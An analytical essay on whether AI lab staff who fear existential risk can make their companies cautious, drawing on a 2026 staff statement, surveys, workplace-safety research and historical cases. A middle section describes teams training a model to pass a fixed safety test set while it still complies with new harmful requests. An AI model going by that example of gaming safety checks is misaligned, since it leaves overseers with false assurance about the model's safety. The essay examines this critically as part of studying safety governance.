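People could sign the statement without believing that AI might kill everyone. It asks for the ability to slow down later and, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* pointed out, does not call for a stop or a pause. Someone who thinks a slowdown will probably never be necessary could still want that ability.

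Some signatories explained in public comments why they signed, and a few expressed doubts. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not think the current pace was dangerous yet, but wanted the option of slowing down in case it became so. Danny Sawyer of Google warned that trying to pace AI development could do more harm than good, but signed because he would prefer a carefully planned attempt to a sudden one during a crisis. Nate Kratzer, a data scientist at Meta, thought good outcomes were the most likely. David Robinson, the OpenAI safety writer who according to Mowshowitz is not especially worried about existential risk, also signed.

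Others were frightened. Elizabeth Edwards-Appell, who manages operations staff at Anthropic, wrote that the industry was trying to build things smarter than people without knowing how to control them, which she called "insane and suicidal". Swante Scholz of Google worried that his own company was making existential risks much more likely. An anonymous Google employee wanted a world where their children could live full lives and not be "wiped out". But only about one in ten of the 70 comments in akrolsmir's copy plainly refers to extinction, human survival or humanity losing power for good. The rest mention cyberattacks, unemployment, the concentration of power or the speed of change. Commenters chose to write, so they may not be typical of everyone who signed.

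A signature is also weak evidence that someone would accept personal consequences. OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the statement, according to Gold's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*. Sam Altman said that OpenAI had helped to shape its wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), so an OpenAI engineer who signed was agreeing with the chief executive. The signatories included both Hadfield, who saw no danger in the current pace, and Jacob Coxon, who was alarmed enough to resign from Anthropic six weeks later.

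Some staff who did not sign may also be concerned. The 190 people who added their names after the first day presumably held much the same views on 28 July, and others may never have seen the statement. Nearly a quarter of the original signatories withheld their names, including dozens at Anthropic, whose chief executive had signed. More nervous colleagues may not have signed at all. Connor Leahy of ControlAI, a non-profit that lobbies for AI regulation, said in The Straits Times' *Inside the snowballing conversations at AI companies about a doomsday* that people had long avoided speaking too publicly for fear of seeming alarmist.

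Some worried employees may also have objected to the request itself. Joseph Krisciunas of OpenAI signed with mixed feelings because he distrusts how governments might use powerful technology. Someone who distrusts governments a little more could fear AI just as much and refuse to sign. A person who wants all the labs to stop immediately might see little point in asking a government to develop tools.

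The percentages in the table are therefore best read as the minimum share of staff who want some way of slowing AI down. The share who fear extinction could be higher or lower than these figures.

### What employees have said in their own names

After Coxon resigned on 8 September 2026, several of his former colleagues were much more explicit than the statement had been. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, wrote the same day that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" He put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade, according to TheWrap's *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'* (2026). He considered the risk from existing models low, but he feared a superintelligence that emerges when AI systems repeatedly improve themselves, and he said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning one.

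People at other labs made similar remarks, usually without a number. On 11 September Andreas Kirsch of Google DeepMind wrote that he was worried AI would "kill us all", and Julie Steele, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said that AI companies needed to slow down. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer.

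Hubinger's 10% is a judgement that nobody could derive from data. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, a figure like this can be shorthand inside a lab for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. Two colleagues who both say 10% may mean different things. Even so, someone who sincerely gives that figure does not need an outsider to explain that the risk is real.

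In September, Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, said that many people at OpenAI had not deeply absorbed what was at stake. He said that people at Anthropic understood the stakes well but believed they had to get there first because nobody else would act responsibly. Neither remark comes with data. If he is right, general outreach could still change beliefs at OpenAI, but at Anthropic it would mostly repeat what people already think. It would be more useful there to challenge the belief that they have to get there first.

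Samuel Marks, who leads a safety research team at Anthropic, wrote that more senior employees are generally more concerned. This is a problem for Larsen's argument that good thinking among ordinary staff improves leaders' decisions. If leaders are already the most worried people in the company, their staff can add little to their general concern. Staff could still tell them about a particular danger they had missed, or press them to act on fears they already have. The research leaders who signed *Pacing the Frontier* fit Marks's description, but organisers and journalists are also most likely to seek and notice signatures from senior people.

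### Doubters inside the companies

Many people at the labs do not share these fears. The BBC spoke to several current and former employees of companies including OpenAI, Meta and DeepMind who doubted AI would cause mass deaths, according to *Jo të gjithë punonjësit e AI-së besojnë*, Mesazhi's Albanian summary of the BBC report. Some answered the latest warnings with "Lol" or "Haaaaaa". A former OpenAI employee who had known Coxon there thought his fears were exaggerated because Coxon gave so little detail or evidence. Colin Fraser, a data scientist at Meta, argued there was no real evidence that models would inevitably pursue goals that led to people's deaths.

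Their main objection is that the warnings depend on hypothetical scenarios. For example, Coxon had suggested that AI agents might make and use biological weapons, without explaining how. Because the disagreement is about a step in the argument, repeating the conclusion more forcefully is unlikely to settle it. An advocate would have to supply the missing steps, which Shah found most people could not do.

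Rishub Jain, who worked at DeepMind for seven years before founding an AI safety company, gave another reason for the mockery. He said people in the industry had spent years discussing the idea that AI would kill everyone, and had not just come to it the previous week. Some apparent scoffing may therefore come from people who are tired of the subject, and a general talk would have little to offer them either.

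Other staff have not made up their minds. Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026) reports that hours before Coxon's announcement, Aidan Clark, a vice-president of research at OpenAI, wrote that he was asking himself for the first time whether things were moving too fast, and that he wasn't sure. His name was not on the July list. An hour is probably better spent on a senior person who has only just begun to wonder than on a colleague who is already convinced or contemptuous.

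Ghaffary noted in *Silicon Valley voices growing concern over existential risks of AI* that outsiders often suspect talk of extinction is a way to advertise powerful products or win favourable regulation. Coxon denied this, and said that executives and senior researchers expressed more fear in private than to the press. The suspicion is more plausible for a company's official statements than for an employee who resigns and accuses the company of recklessness. But all public remarks come from people who chose to speak, so they cannot show how common a view is.

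### Surveys of the wider field

Surveys of AI researchers avoid part of this problem because the organisers choose whom to invite. But few of the people surveyed work at frontier labs, and two of the largest surveys seem at first to contradict each other.

In October 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published in leading AI venues. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reported that between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question, saw at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would lead to outcomes as bad as human extinction. The median estimate was 5% on most versions of the question and 10% on one.

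In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) asked researchers to describe in their own words the one thing about AI that most worried them. Malicious use came first, mentioned by 10.6% of the 3,718 who answered, followed by misuse, misinformation and the loss of jobs. Only 3.4% mentioned existential risk, and 4.0% mentioned alignment and control. Including answers about disempowerment, advanced AI or unspecified safety fears brings the total to at most 12%. The true figure may be lower because one answer could fall into several categories.

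Both results can be true. A researcher may think there is a 5% chance of extinction, most of it decades away, and still worry most about the false news stories people are reading now. The AI Impacts survey measured how likely researchers thought a catastrophe was when asked directly, while O'Donovan and colleagues measured whether it was at the front of their minds. Outreach that led researchers to prioritize a risk they already believed in would achieve something even if nobody's estimate of its probability changed.

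Each team has criticised the other's method. O'Donovan and colleagues thought that asking for the probability of extinction treats researchers as if they could foresee the future, and hides how varied their worries are. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* also reported concerns that the AI Impacts survey leaned towards alarm. Katja Grace, who leads that survey, replied in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that the invitation did not mention risk and that 15% of the people contacted took part, against 4% for O'Donovan and colleagues' survey. O'Donovan and colleagues give their response rate as 7.6%, but that counts everyone who started the questionnaire, and the 4,260 responses they analysed came from 4.3% of the people they had invited.

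Researchers who had barely thought about smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%, which is Grace's best evidence that worried people did not distort her result. This answers the charge of bias, but it also shows that the figure may mean little, since people can give it about a subject they have hardly considered. The contradictory answers in Field's survey are a reason for the same caution.

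Neither survey gives a good estimate for frontier lab staff. In the one by O'Donovan and colleagues, 77% of respondents worked at universities or research organisations. Respondents at companies were more likely than the rest to think that the public worries too much about AI's risks, so people in industry are not necessarily more alarmed. But 5% of respondents who believed that artificial general intelligence was inevitable named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1% of those who did not believe this. Most frontier lab staff probably do believe it.

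Both surveys are also old. O'Donovan and colleagues collected their answers in June and July 2024. Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025) noted that this was before the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. It was also two years before the Hugging Face hack, which Coxon said had increased his alarm.

A lab could settle much of this by surveying its staff anonymously. The lab would need to ask separately how likely they think a catastrophe is, what they want the company to do about it, and what they would be willing to do themselves.

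### Worried, but about what to do?

People who commented on *Pacing the Frontier* agreed far more about the problem than about the remedy. Francesca Surraco of Anthropic wanted binding regulation immediately. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI wanted to start by making companies disclose more about how they train their most advanced models and use them internally. His colleague Micah Carroll thought the world might soon need an internationally coordinated slowdown or an indefinite ban, while Dylan Moore, also at OpenAI, insisted that the United States must keep its lead. Grace Atwood of Anthropic asked the industry to redirect more of its effort to safety, but did not want it to do less research.

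Several people supported the statement without knowing what it would involve. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI could not say what form the tools should take, and Lauren Deason of Meta wanted much more clarity about what pacing the frontier means. Luke Drago of Thinking Machines feared that many proposals for a slowdown would put AI under the control of a few people. They had all already accepted that the pace of AI might have to change, so another talk about the danger would not have told them which policies to support.

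Outreach to people like them can do little to raise c, the chance of a lasting change of mind in the worked calculation, if that change is simply becoming worried. It could do more to raise d, the chance that a concerned employee affects a decision, and g, the chance that the effect is good, by helping employees choose a measure and find out who at the company can adopt it. Wentworth recommended something close to this in 2023, except that the people who need to know which decision to aim at are now the employees themselves. The case for general outreach is stronger at Google and Meta, where far smaller shares of the staff signed, although the signatures alone cannot show that people there are less worried.

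*Pacing the Frontier* offers little that staff could request from their own employers, because it is addressed to the US government and no manager at a lab can grant its requests. John Schulman's comment came closer. He wanted the labs to start designing ways to coordinate voluntarily before the government gets involved.

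## Why concerned staff may not make a cautious company

A lab could employ thousands of people who fear existential risk and agree on what the company should do about it, and still act recklessly. In his discussion with Larsen, Wentworth argued that as a company grows, its incentives increasingly outweigh what its employees want as individuals. He thought managers had little control over these incentives, and he expected them to be much the same at most companies.

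### Visible work and valuable work

In a very small company, everyone understands everyone else's work, so colleagues can tell who is doing something useful. Wentworth thought this started to become harder at about ten people. Beyond that size, managers award pay rises and promotions for work whose value they can easily see, and employees learn to do that kind of work. He gave the example of software engineers at Google, who he said would rather build an eye-catching new feature that counts towards promotion than fix a serious bug whose effects are hard to measure.

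The damage builds up over time. Middle managers control much of what their superiors see, and those who pass on good news and hold back bad news tend to get promoted, whether or not they mean to deceive anyone. They then have a reason to defend the rules that helped them, and new employees copy the people around them. Wentworth concluded that companies rarely become more competent, and that more often a new company replaces an old one, or one good unit inside a company grows until it dominates the rest.

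He made exceptions for firms that quickly find out whether their work was any good, such as financial trading firms, and for companies made up of small, mostly independent teams. He thought talking to ordinary staff made more sense at companies with independent teams. OpenAI was partly like that in 2025, according to the engineer who helped build Codex.

Wentworth cited no data, but an OpenAI employee described similar incentives in a comment on *Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees*, a LessWrong post. The employee wrote that alignment work got a huge boost if someone could argue that it would make models more capable or prevent an embarrassing failure in a product on sale, while it was hard to get support for abstract research with no obvious use. The employee thought this probably explained why so much work labelled "alignment" was about GPT-5, a model OpenAI was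 then selling, rather than AGI.

### Passing the tests without being safe

In Wentworth's main example of bad incentives at a lab, one team writes a set of safety tests (called evaluations, or evals), and the company will release a product only if it passes. Every other team then has a reason to build products that pass, which may not be the same as building products that are safe.

Suppose a company's safety tests consist of 200 requests for help with making weapons, and a new model complies with 40 of them. The product team trains the model to refuse those requests. It now refuses all 200, so the leaders who approve the release see a perfect score, but it might still comply with 30 out of 200 new requests. Nobody has lied, and everyone on the team may sincerely believe that AI could be dangerous. But the team gets publicity, and perhaps bonuses and promotions, when the product comes out,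 while nobody is rewarded for writing new requests.

Larsen asked whether a company could develop a culture that resisted gaming its tests. Wentworth said the classic solution was to stay below ten people, so that everyone would know enough to notice the gaming. He said a larger company could design better tests, keep them secret, reward teams for holding back products that fail, and reward anyone who discovers a new kind of failure, but he expected all of these measures to work imperfectly. Larsen added that the problem would be worse if several labs used the same tests to coordinate, because nobody would know enough about the other labs' work to spot the gaming.

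Concern among the staff would help a little. Wentworth granted that if everyone knows teams game the tests, more people will watch for it. He thought other rules would be easier to keep, for example a ban on publishing advances in capabilities, because anyone can see when somebody has broken it. Worried employees could therefore police a publication ban mostly by paying attention, but to police safety tests they would also need access to the results and time to examine them.

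### When everyone knows that a mistake is fatal

Larsen replied that staff who all know a mistake is fatal have a selfish reason to prevent it, whatever the company rewards. This argument is most convincing when the mistake is obvious, its effects are immediate and nobody else is about to make it. A gamed safety test may meet none of these conditions.

Someone can also fear extinction and still gain by risking it, because most of the loss would fall on other people. In one example from Katja Grace's *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (AI Impacts, 2022), a person can hire a human lawyer for $10,000 or an AI lawyer for $100. They believe that relying on such systems is gradually taking power away from humanity, and care about this. But hiring the AI lawyer would add very little to the problem, and they are not willing to pay an extra $9,900 to avoid doing so.

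In the other example, a person can either deploy the largest AI model so far or try to call off the project, and trying to call it off would badly damage their career. They think there is a 1% chance that this model is the one that threatens humanity. They value humanity's future a great deal, but less than ten times as much as their career, so a 1% chance of losing that future matters less to them than a tenth of their career. Grace adds that if they expect someone else to take the same risk anyway, they have even less reason to stop.

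The table extends this example, assuming that the person would lose their whole career by stopping. It shows how much they must value humanity's future, as a multiple of their career, before stopping is worthwhile for them.

| Chance that the model is fatal | Nobody else would build it | 90% chance that someone else would build it anyway |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 times | 1,000 times |
| 10% | 10 times | 100 times |
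| 100% | 1 time | 10 times |

Larsen's argument applies to the bottom row, where almost anyone would stop if nobody else would build the model. But an employee who puts the chance of extinction at 10% over a decade will usually put the chance from any single model much lower, perhaps near 1%. In the right-hand column, even people who are certain have little reason to stop, because stopping achieves so little if a rival goes ahead. Larsen's reply works only if the rival's staff have the same knowledge.

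Some people would refuse on principle without doing any such sum. A company can replace them, though, unless many refuse together.

### Responsible employees, irresponsible company

*Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees* argues that, for a company that cares only about money, the end of the world is no worse than bankruptcy. Suppose such a company must choose between a 10% chance of destroying the world and the certain loss of 20% of its market. If its value is proportional to its market share, the gamble costs it 10% of its value on average and caution costs it 20%, so it gambles. The post describes ways this could happen without anyone planning it, even if every employee would prefer caution.

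One reason is selective hiring. Suppose the true risk is 10%, and applicants' estimates are spread evenly between 0% and 20%. If only those who estimate less than 5% take jobs at the company, its staff will all sincerely believe the risk is lower than it is, with an average estimate of 2.5%. A company might also hire people who are too shy to object, so its managers never hear about disagreements.

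Employees may also think objecting is pointless. If a company dismisses or sidelines anyone who refuses to help, and someone else then does the work, the objector has lost their position and prevented nothing. Refusing would matter if everyone did it together, but each employee has to decide without knowing what the others will do. The post still recommends refusing, because delays and less skilled replacements set the company back.

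Staff can also miss a danger because the relevant information is spread across teams. If recognising the danger requires three facts, and three teams that seldom talk each know one of them, nobody knows enough to be alarmed. An employee who does put the facts together may simply leave the company.

The author offered these mechanisms as possibilities and asked people with inside knowledge which ones were real. The OpenAI employee thought that selective hiring was "very real", because many people worried about existential risk refused to join the company and others left, often from stress. Hardly anyone was fired for caring about the risk, and people mostly left because they felt sidelined or unhappy. Deliberately separating teams probably explained little, since teams in big companies don't talk to one another by default. Even when they do talk, changing what they are doing often takes a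 lot of work from senior managers.

The employee also guessed that the vast majority of people at OpenAI did not take existential risk from AGI seriously. If so, OpenAI was not a company full of worried people, and its conduct at the time is weak evidence about whether such a company would behave recklessly. Larsen could still be right that persuading more employees would help. The comment was one person's impression, and the petition and resignations of 2026 suggest that concern has since become more common.

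### What studies of workplace safety found

Psychologists have studied related questions for decades in workplaces where mistakes injure people. Much of their research is about safety climate, which means how employees perceive their employer's safety policies, procedures and practices. *Workplace Safety* (Christian, Bradley-Geist and colleagues, 2009) combined results from factories, hospitals, mines, oil platforms and other workplaces to calculate how closely several measures were correlated with accidents and injuries. The closer a correlation is to −1, the more consistently accidents fall as the measure rises, while 0 means no relationship.

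| Measure | Correlation with accidents and injuries | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Safety climate of a whole group | −0.39 | 13 samples, 421 groups |
| Safety climate as one person perceives it | −0.14 | 27 samples, 27,639 people |
| One person's knowledge of safety | −0.11 (could be chance) | 3 samples, 461 people |

Squaring the correlations shows that a group's climate accounts for about 15% of the variation, and an individual's view of it for about 2%. Employees who knew more about safety behaved more safely, with a strong correlation of 0.61, but those studies relied largely on self-reported behaviour. Few studies measured the link between knowledge and actual accidents, so it remains uncertain.

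These results fit Wentworth's view that the organisation matters more than what any one employee thinks. But part of the gap may be statistical, because each person has few accidents, which makes individual differences hard to detect.

A good safety climate may also be partly a result of having few accidents. *Safety Climate and Injuries* (Beus, Payne and colleagues, 2010) separated studies that measured climate before the injuries from studies that measured it afterwards. Climate correlated at −0.24 with later injuries, and injuries correlated at −0.29 with later climate, so each seems to influence the other about equally. Climate also predicted injuries less well over longer periods.

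Beus and colleagues found that employees' perception of their managers' commitment to safety predicted later injuries more reliably than any other part of safety climate they examined, with a correlation of −0.30. Employees' own attitudes to safety correlated only weakly with injuries they had already suffered, at −0.09. The correlation for whole groups was −0.29, but it came from only 42 groups. There is no comparable figure for whether better attitudes lead to fewer injuries later, which an organiser of outreach would most like to know.

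Safety training is the closest ordinary equivalent to outreach. An analysis of 100 samples of workers found that training raised knowledge by 0.87 standard deviations, a large effect, but raised voluntary safety behaviour, such as helping colleagues to work safely, by only 0.25. Gates and Hobbhahn also saw AI researchers change their minds far more often than their behaviour.

Safety is a harder problem for a frontier lab than for a factory. Factory workers see minor injuries and learn from them, but nobody would survive an extinction to learn from it. Factory workers are also the people who get hurt, so they have a strong personal reason to be careful. The studies can suggest where to look for a cause of safe conduct, but not how much a lab's safety climate reduces existential risk.

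People can also mean well without being skilled at running something dangerous. *Carefully bootstrapped alignment is organizationally hard* recounts a conversation with someone who listed organisations they trusted to handle AGI. The author thought the list reflected general trustworthiness rather than the specific abilities needed to develop AGI safely. High-reliability organisations can run hazardous operations for years with very few serious failures. The list included Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind LessWrong, which the author did not consider a high-reliability organisation.

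### Whether employees' values shape what a company does

Larsen's side can point to research on American politics. In *Red, blue, and purple firms* (2017), Gupta, Briscoe and Hambrick asked whether employees' political values predict how much a company does for society beyond what the law requires. They rated Fortune 500 companies from liberal to conservative using 1.4 million political donations by the companies' employees.

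According to Gupta's summary for LSE's business blog, the researchers compared employees' political leanings with three things from 1998 to 2012: a social responsibility rating used by investors, the share of women in top management, and whether the company's health insurance covered same-sex partners. Companies with more liberal staff did better on all three, even after the researchers allowed for the chief executive's politics. The staff's values had more influence than those of the chief executive or the top management team, according to Penn State's *Research reveals that a donor’s company is best predictor of political leanings*. In industries such as technology and finance, the difference between liberal and conservative companies was equivalent to four extra female executives over ten years.

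Some of the details are encouraging for advocates of general outreach. The relationship was stronger in companies that depend heavily on skilled people, as frontier labs do. Gupta's explanation was that such companies leave more decisions to employees lower down. The relationship was also stronger where other companies in the industry did little, and where the chief executive had been with the company for a long time.

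But the study was observational, so liberal employees may have chosen companies that already had these policies. Penn State notes that companies attract workers who share their politics. Insuring employees' partners also costs a company far less than delaying its main product. The findings make it more plausible that employees' values influence decisions, especially inexpensive ones, but they provide little evidence about a decision that might lose the market to a rival.

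### Speaking up and being heard

A company cannot respond to a concern that nobody expresses. In *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin, 2003), 85% of the 40 employees interviewed recalled at least one time when they had felt unable to raise an important concern with a boss. Their most common reason was fear of being seen in a bad light.

Employees can share many ideas and still keep many others to themselves. Researchers writing for RSM, the Rotterdam School of Management, found that how much employees speak up is independent of how much they deliberately hold back. Busy discussions on a lab's internal messaging service are therefore weak evidence that its leaders hear everything that worries their staff.

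Spreading a concern widely could even make each person less likely to report it. *The Voice Bystander Effect* (Hussain et al., 2019) found that when more employees knew a piece of information, each felt less responsible for telling a manager, since everyone could assume that someone else had done it. Larsen hoped that shared knowledge would make every employee act, but it could have the opposite effect unless the company makes a particular person responsible for reporting the danger.

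The kind of message matters too. In 2017 Chamberlin and colleagues combined many earlier studies and found that employees who suggested improvements tended to get better performance ratings, while those who warned about harmful practices tended to get worse ones. So an engineer who proposes a better safety test may be rated higher than one who says the current test is useless, even if they want the same change. But some warnings cannot be phrased as suggestions for improvement, including the one from the engineers at Morton Thiokol.

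### The night before the Challenger launch

Morton Thiokol built the booster rockets for NASA's space shuttle. Rubber rings sealed the joints between the sections of each booster. In July 1985, Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, warned in a memo that the seals could fail and cause a catastrophe. Thiokol formed a team to solve the problem, but the team's members complained that they could not get the help they needed.

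On 27 January 1986, the evening before the shuttle Challenger was due to launch from Florida, forecasters expected a freezing night. Boisjoly and his colleagues feared that cold would make the rubber seals too stiff to hold back hot gas. They estimated that the seals would be at about 29°F (−2°C). The coldest earlier launch had been at 53°F, and gas had leaked past a seal on that flight. In a conference call, Thiokol advised NASA not to launch below 53°F.

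NASA's managers attacked the reasoning. They pointed out that gas had also leaked on a flight at 75°F, and one asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April. Another said he was appalled by the advice but would not launch against it, so Thiokol could still have stopped the launch by holding firm.

Thiokol's staff left the call to talk among themselves. Boisjoly and another engineer, Arnold Thompson, argued their case again. A senior manager, Jerald Mason, then told Robert Lund, the head of engineering, to "take off your engineering hat and put on your management hat". Lund had supported the engineers, but he changed his mind. Four managers made the decision without asking the engineers to vote, and the company told NASA to go ahead. When a NASA manager asked whether anyone on the call disagreed, nobody spoke. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people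 on board.

The engineers had nearly everything an outreach organiser could hope to provide. They were worried, they understood the danger, and they took a specific request to the people who could grant it. For part of the evening they had persuaded the right person. But they had no vote, and their managers wanted to please an important customer. The presidential commission that investigated the accident found that the NASA officials who made the final launch decision never learned of the engineers' objections.

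They also lacked a convincing analysis, although they had the data for one. The discussion that night focused on flights with damaged seals, which had occurred in both warm and cool weather. The commission also included the undamaged flights, and found damage on only 3 of the 20 flights at 66°F or above but on all 4 flights at 63°F or below. That comparison might have been harder to dismiss than the engineers' judgement that the cold was dangerous. Boisjoly later testified that the engineers had to prove the launch unsafe, when normally they would have had to prove it safe.

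The sociologist Diane Vaughan gave a less flattering account of the engineers in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), arguing that they and their managers had together come to accept damaged seals as normal because flight after flight had come back safely. When the engineers asked NASA in January 1986 to treat such damage as intolerable, they had already helped to approve it several times. On her account, they needed to object earlier and to agree in advance on how much damage would stop a launch.

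Larsen imagines an employee who sees an alarming graph and halts the training run. Boisjoly had similarly alarming evidence but no power to halt anything. An engineer who can stop a run without permission may therefore be worth more to a lab than many who can only advise against it.

### The petition of July 1945

The scientists who petitioned President Truman about the atomic bomb were in an even weaker position. Leo Szilard, a physicist at the Manhattan Project's laboratory in Chicago, had helped persuade the US government to develop the bomb because he feared that Germany would build one first. After Germany's defeat, he wanted to stop the US from using the bomb on Japanese cities.

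Szilard began by trying to persuade people with influence over policy. In May 1945 he and two colleagues visited James Byrnes, a close adviser to Truman who was about to become secretary of state. By Szilard's account, Byrnes was more interested in how the bomb might make the Soviet Union easier to deal with. On 1 June a government committee advised using the bomb against Japan as soon as possible and without warning. Two weeks later, four leading scientists on the project, including Robert Oppenheimer, who ran the Los Alamos laboratory, reported that they saw no acceptable alternative to military use.

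Szilard then asked his colleagues to sign a petition to Truman. The final version, dated 17 July, had 70 signatures, including his own. It asked Truman not to use the bomb unless the United States had published detailed terms of surrender and Japan, knowing them, had still refused to surrender. Szilard had also sent a version to the physicist Edward Teller at Los Alamos and asked him to circulate it there. Teller consulted Oppenheimer and decided not to.

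The petition went through the organisation whose plans it opposed. Szilard gave it to Arthur Compton, who oversaw the Chicago laboratory, and Compton passed it to the Army. General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, had it by late July but did not forward it to the secretary of war's office until 1 August. Truman was abroad and apparently never saw it. The United States dropped the first bomb on Hiroshima on 6 August.

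Timing was one of the scientists' difficulties. They signed the petition a day after the first successful test of a bomb, when the Army no longer needed most of them to use it. A strike in Chicago would have come too late, and secrecy rules prevented an appeal to the public. A year earlier the scientists would have had much more power, but far fewer of them were worried, since Germany was still fighting. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos in late 1944 after learning that Germany had no serious bomb project, but he left alone and the work continued.

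The scientists also disagreed about what they wanted. On 12 July Compton had arranged a poll of 150 of them in Chicago. Only 15% chose using the bomb in whatever way would be most effective militarily, and 2% wanted no use at all. The most popular answer, with 46%, was a military demonstration in Japan followed by another chance to surrender. Since a "military demonstration" could mean an attack on a city, officials who wanted to use the bomb could count these scientists as supporters.

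Even Szilard's petition, which asked Truman not to use the atomic bomb unless Japan had refused detailed public terms of surrender, could be interpreted in more than one way. On 26 July 1945 the Allies published terms, and Japan's government did not accept them. The terms did not mention the atomic bomb or say what would happen to the emperor, so Szilard could fairly have called them inadequate. But Truman could have replied that he had done roughly what the petition asked. A lab's leaders could likewise say they had met a request to "take safety seriously", even if the staff who made it disagreed.

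### Inside the company or in public

After the war, many of the same scientists succeeded by speaking publicly. They formed associations, gave talks and lobbied Congress against a bill they thought would leave atomic energy under military control. Congress abandoned the bill and created a civilian commission in 1946. The scientists were not the bill's only opponents, but this time the decision was still open and they could address people who had not made up their minds.

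Speaking publicly is riskier when the audience is one's own company. In *Keeping It Between Us*, Isaakyan and colleagues (2021) found that managers were less willing to support an idea when an employee raised it in front of others than in private. Public suggestions made managers worry about how they looked. But related research found that employees who habitually speak in front of others are better able to change their organisation in the long run. RSM also points out that when concerns are raised privately, colleagues cannot think about the problem together.

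Here "public" means in front of colleagues, so the research does not directly cover an employee who talks to a newspaper. An employer would probably react more strongly to that. Private conversations also cannot create the common knowledge Larsen wanted, because each employee learns what the manager thinks but not how many colleagues agree.

In a 2025 argument with Nate Soares over public statements, Neel Nanda, who preferred internal memos, thought that sharing one's true views in a company-wide channel would reach colleagues at least as well as a public statement. Soares agreed that a brave and honest attempt to change a lab's internal culture was probably even better than a public statement, at least for researchers with little public profile. He guessed that as few as 12 respected people at one lab could change which opinions their colleagues felt able to express.

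Nanda and Soares disagreed about researchers who already speak to the public. Nanda expected that a researcher who called the race to superintelligence insane on podcasts would probably lose permission to give interviews, and might risk being fired for continuing against instructions. He thought any large company would do the same. To him this was little evidence of how the company would treat a technical warning, because the staff who handle the press protect its image, while other people decide which safety techniques to use. Soares replied that if researchers may discuss their hopes for alignment but not their alarm, the public will conclude that scientists have the problem under control. He would rather they tested the rule by voicing their alarm, and left if the company insisted on it.

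Speaking up inside a company has a clear advantage when a decision depends on confidential details and the decision-maker is willing to listen. An engineer can show a manager test results that an outsider may never see. Nanda's advice suits that situation. An Anthropic employee in the same debate said that expressing support for a global moratorium inside the company had carried little penalty, but did not expect the same at other labs.

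Warnings raised inside an organisation are much less useful when they go to the people they criticise, as Szilard found. Boisjoly and his colleague Allan McDonald were heard publicly only after the accident, when they told the commission about the engineers' objections. Their testimony embarrassed Thiokol, which moved both men away from their usual work until members of Congress objected. McDonald then led the redesign of the booster joints. Both men had spoken up inside the company before the launch, but their employer acted on what they knew only when an outside body with the power to demand answers forced it to.

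## Staff pressure and company decisions, 2018 to 2025

Skilled AI staff are harder to replace than the Thiokol engineers were, or the Chicago scientists in July 1945. Between 2018 and 2025 they pressed their employers for changes several times and sometimes won. Only some of these campaigns concerned existential risk, but all are evidence about which requests a company grants and why.

### Google and Project Maven

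In 2018 Google was helping the Pentagon with Project Maven, a programme that used AI to interpret drone footage. Software Ethics Casebook quotes a letter in which employees demanded that the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, cancel Maven and enforce a policy that neither Google nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology.

More than 3,100 people, including dozens of senior engineers, had signed by 4 April, according to eWeek's *Google Employees Asking Company to Withdraw From Pentagon AI Project* (2018). By mid-May about 4,000 had signed and a dozen had resigned, according to Common Dreams' *A Dozen Google Employees Resign Over Pentagon Drone Contract* (2018). Google's parent company, Alphabet, then had about 85,000 employees, so fewer than one in twenty signed. The law professor Kate Andrias, in *The tech workers building AI are scared of it, too*, says employees also asked pointed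 questions at company meetings and set up an online group to discuss how to protest.

At first, the head of Google's cloud business defended the contract at a company-wide meeting, and a spokesman said most people had signed before the company could explain itself, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *'The business of war'*. About two weeks after the resignations, Google met employees and then announced that it would not seek another Maven contract when the existing one ran out in 2019. Privacy International's *Google employees resign to protest work for US military* attributes the decision to the backlash.

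The staff had asked Google to cancel the contract and ban all warfare technology. Google instead let the contract expire and promised not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms. It removed that promise from its public website in February 2025, according to *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026).

Staff pressure is still the best explanation for Google's decision to drop Maven, since the company had defended the contract until the protest grew. But more than a thousand AI researchers also signed an open letter supporting the employees, and Google could drop Maven without giving up the military as a customer. CRN's *Reports* noted that the company was thought at the time to be pursuing a Pentagon cloud contract worth billions of dollars.

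The victory also made later campaigns harder. One of the people who resigned told Nolan that Google cracked down on internal communication afterwards, closing many mailing lists and its internal social network.

### The revolt against OpenAI's board

OpenAI's staff had far more leverage in November 2023 than Google's had in 2018, and they used it against the directors whose job was to restrain the company. OpenAI's non-profit board had a duty to put its mission, that AGI should benefit humanity, ahead of investors' profits. On 17 November four directors, including chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, fired Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with them. They also removed Greg Brockman from the board, and he resigned from the company.

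Employees, including Sutskever, signed a letter demanding that the whole board resign and bring back Altman and Brockman. They wrote that they might otherwise leave "imminently" for a new Microsoft unit that the two men were to run, according to The Guardian. On the morning of Monday 20 November, 505 of a reported 700 employees had signed, according to Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns*. By the end of the day, 747 of 770 had signed, or 97%, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023).

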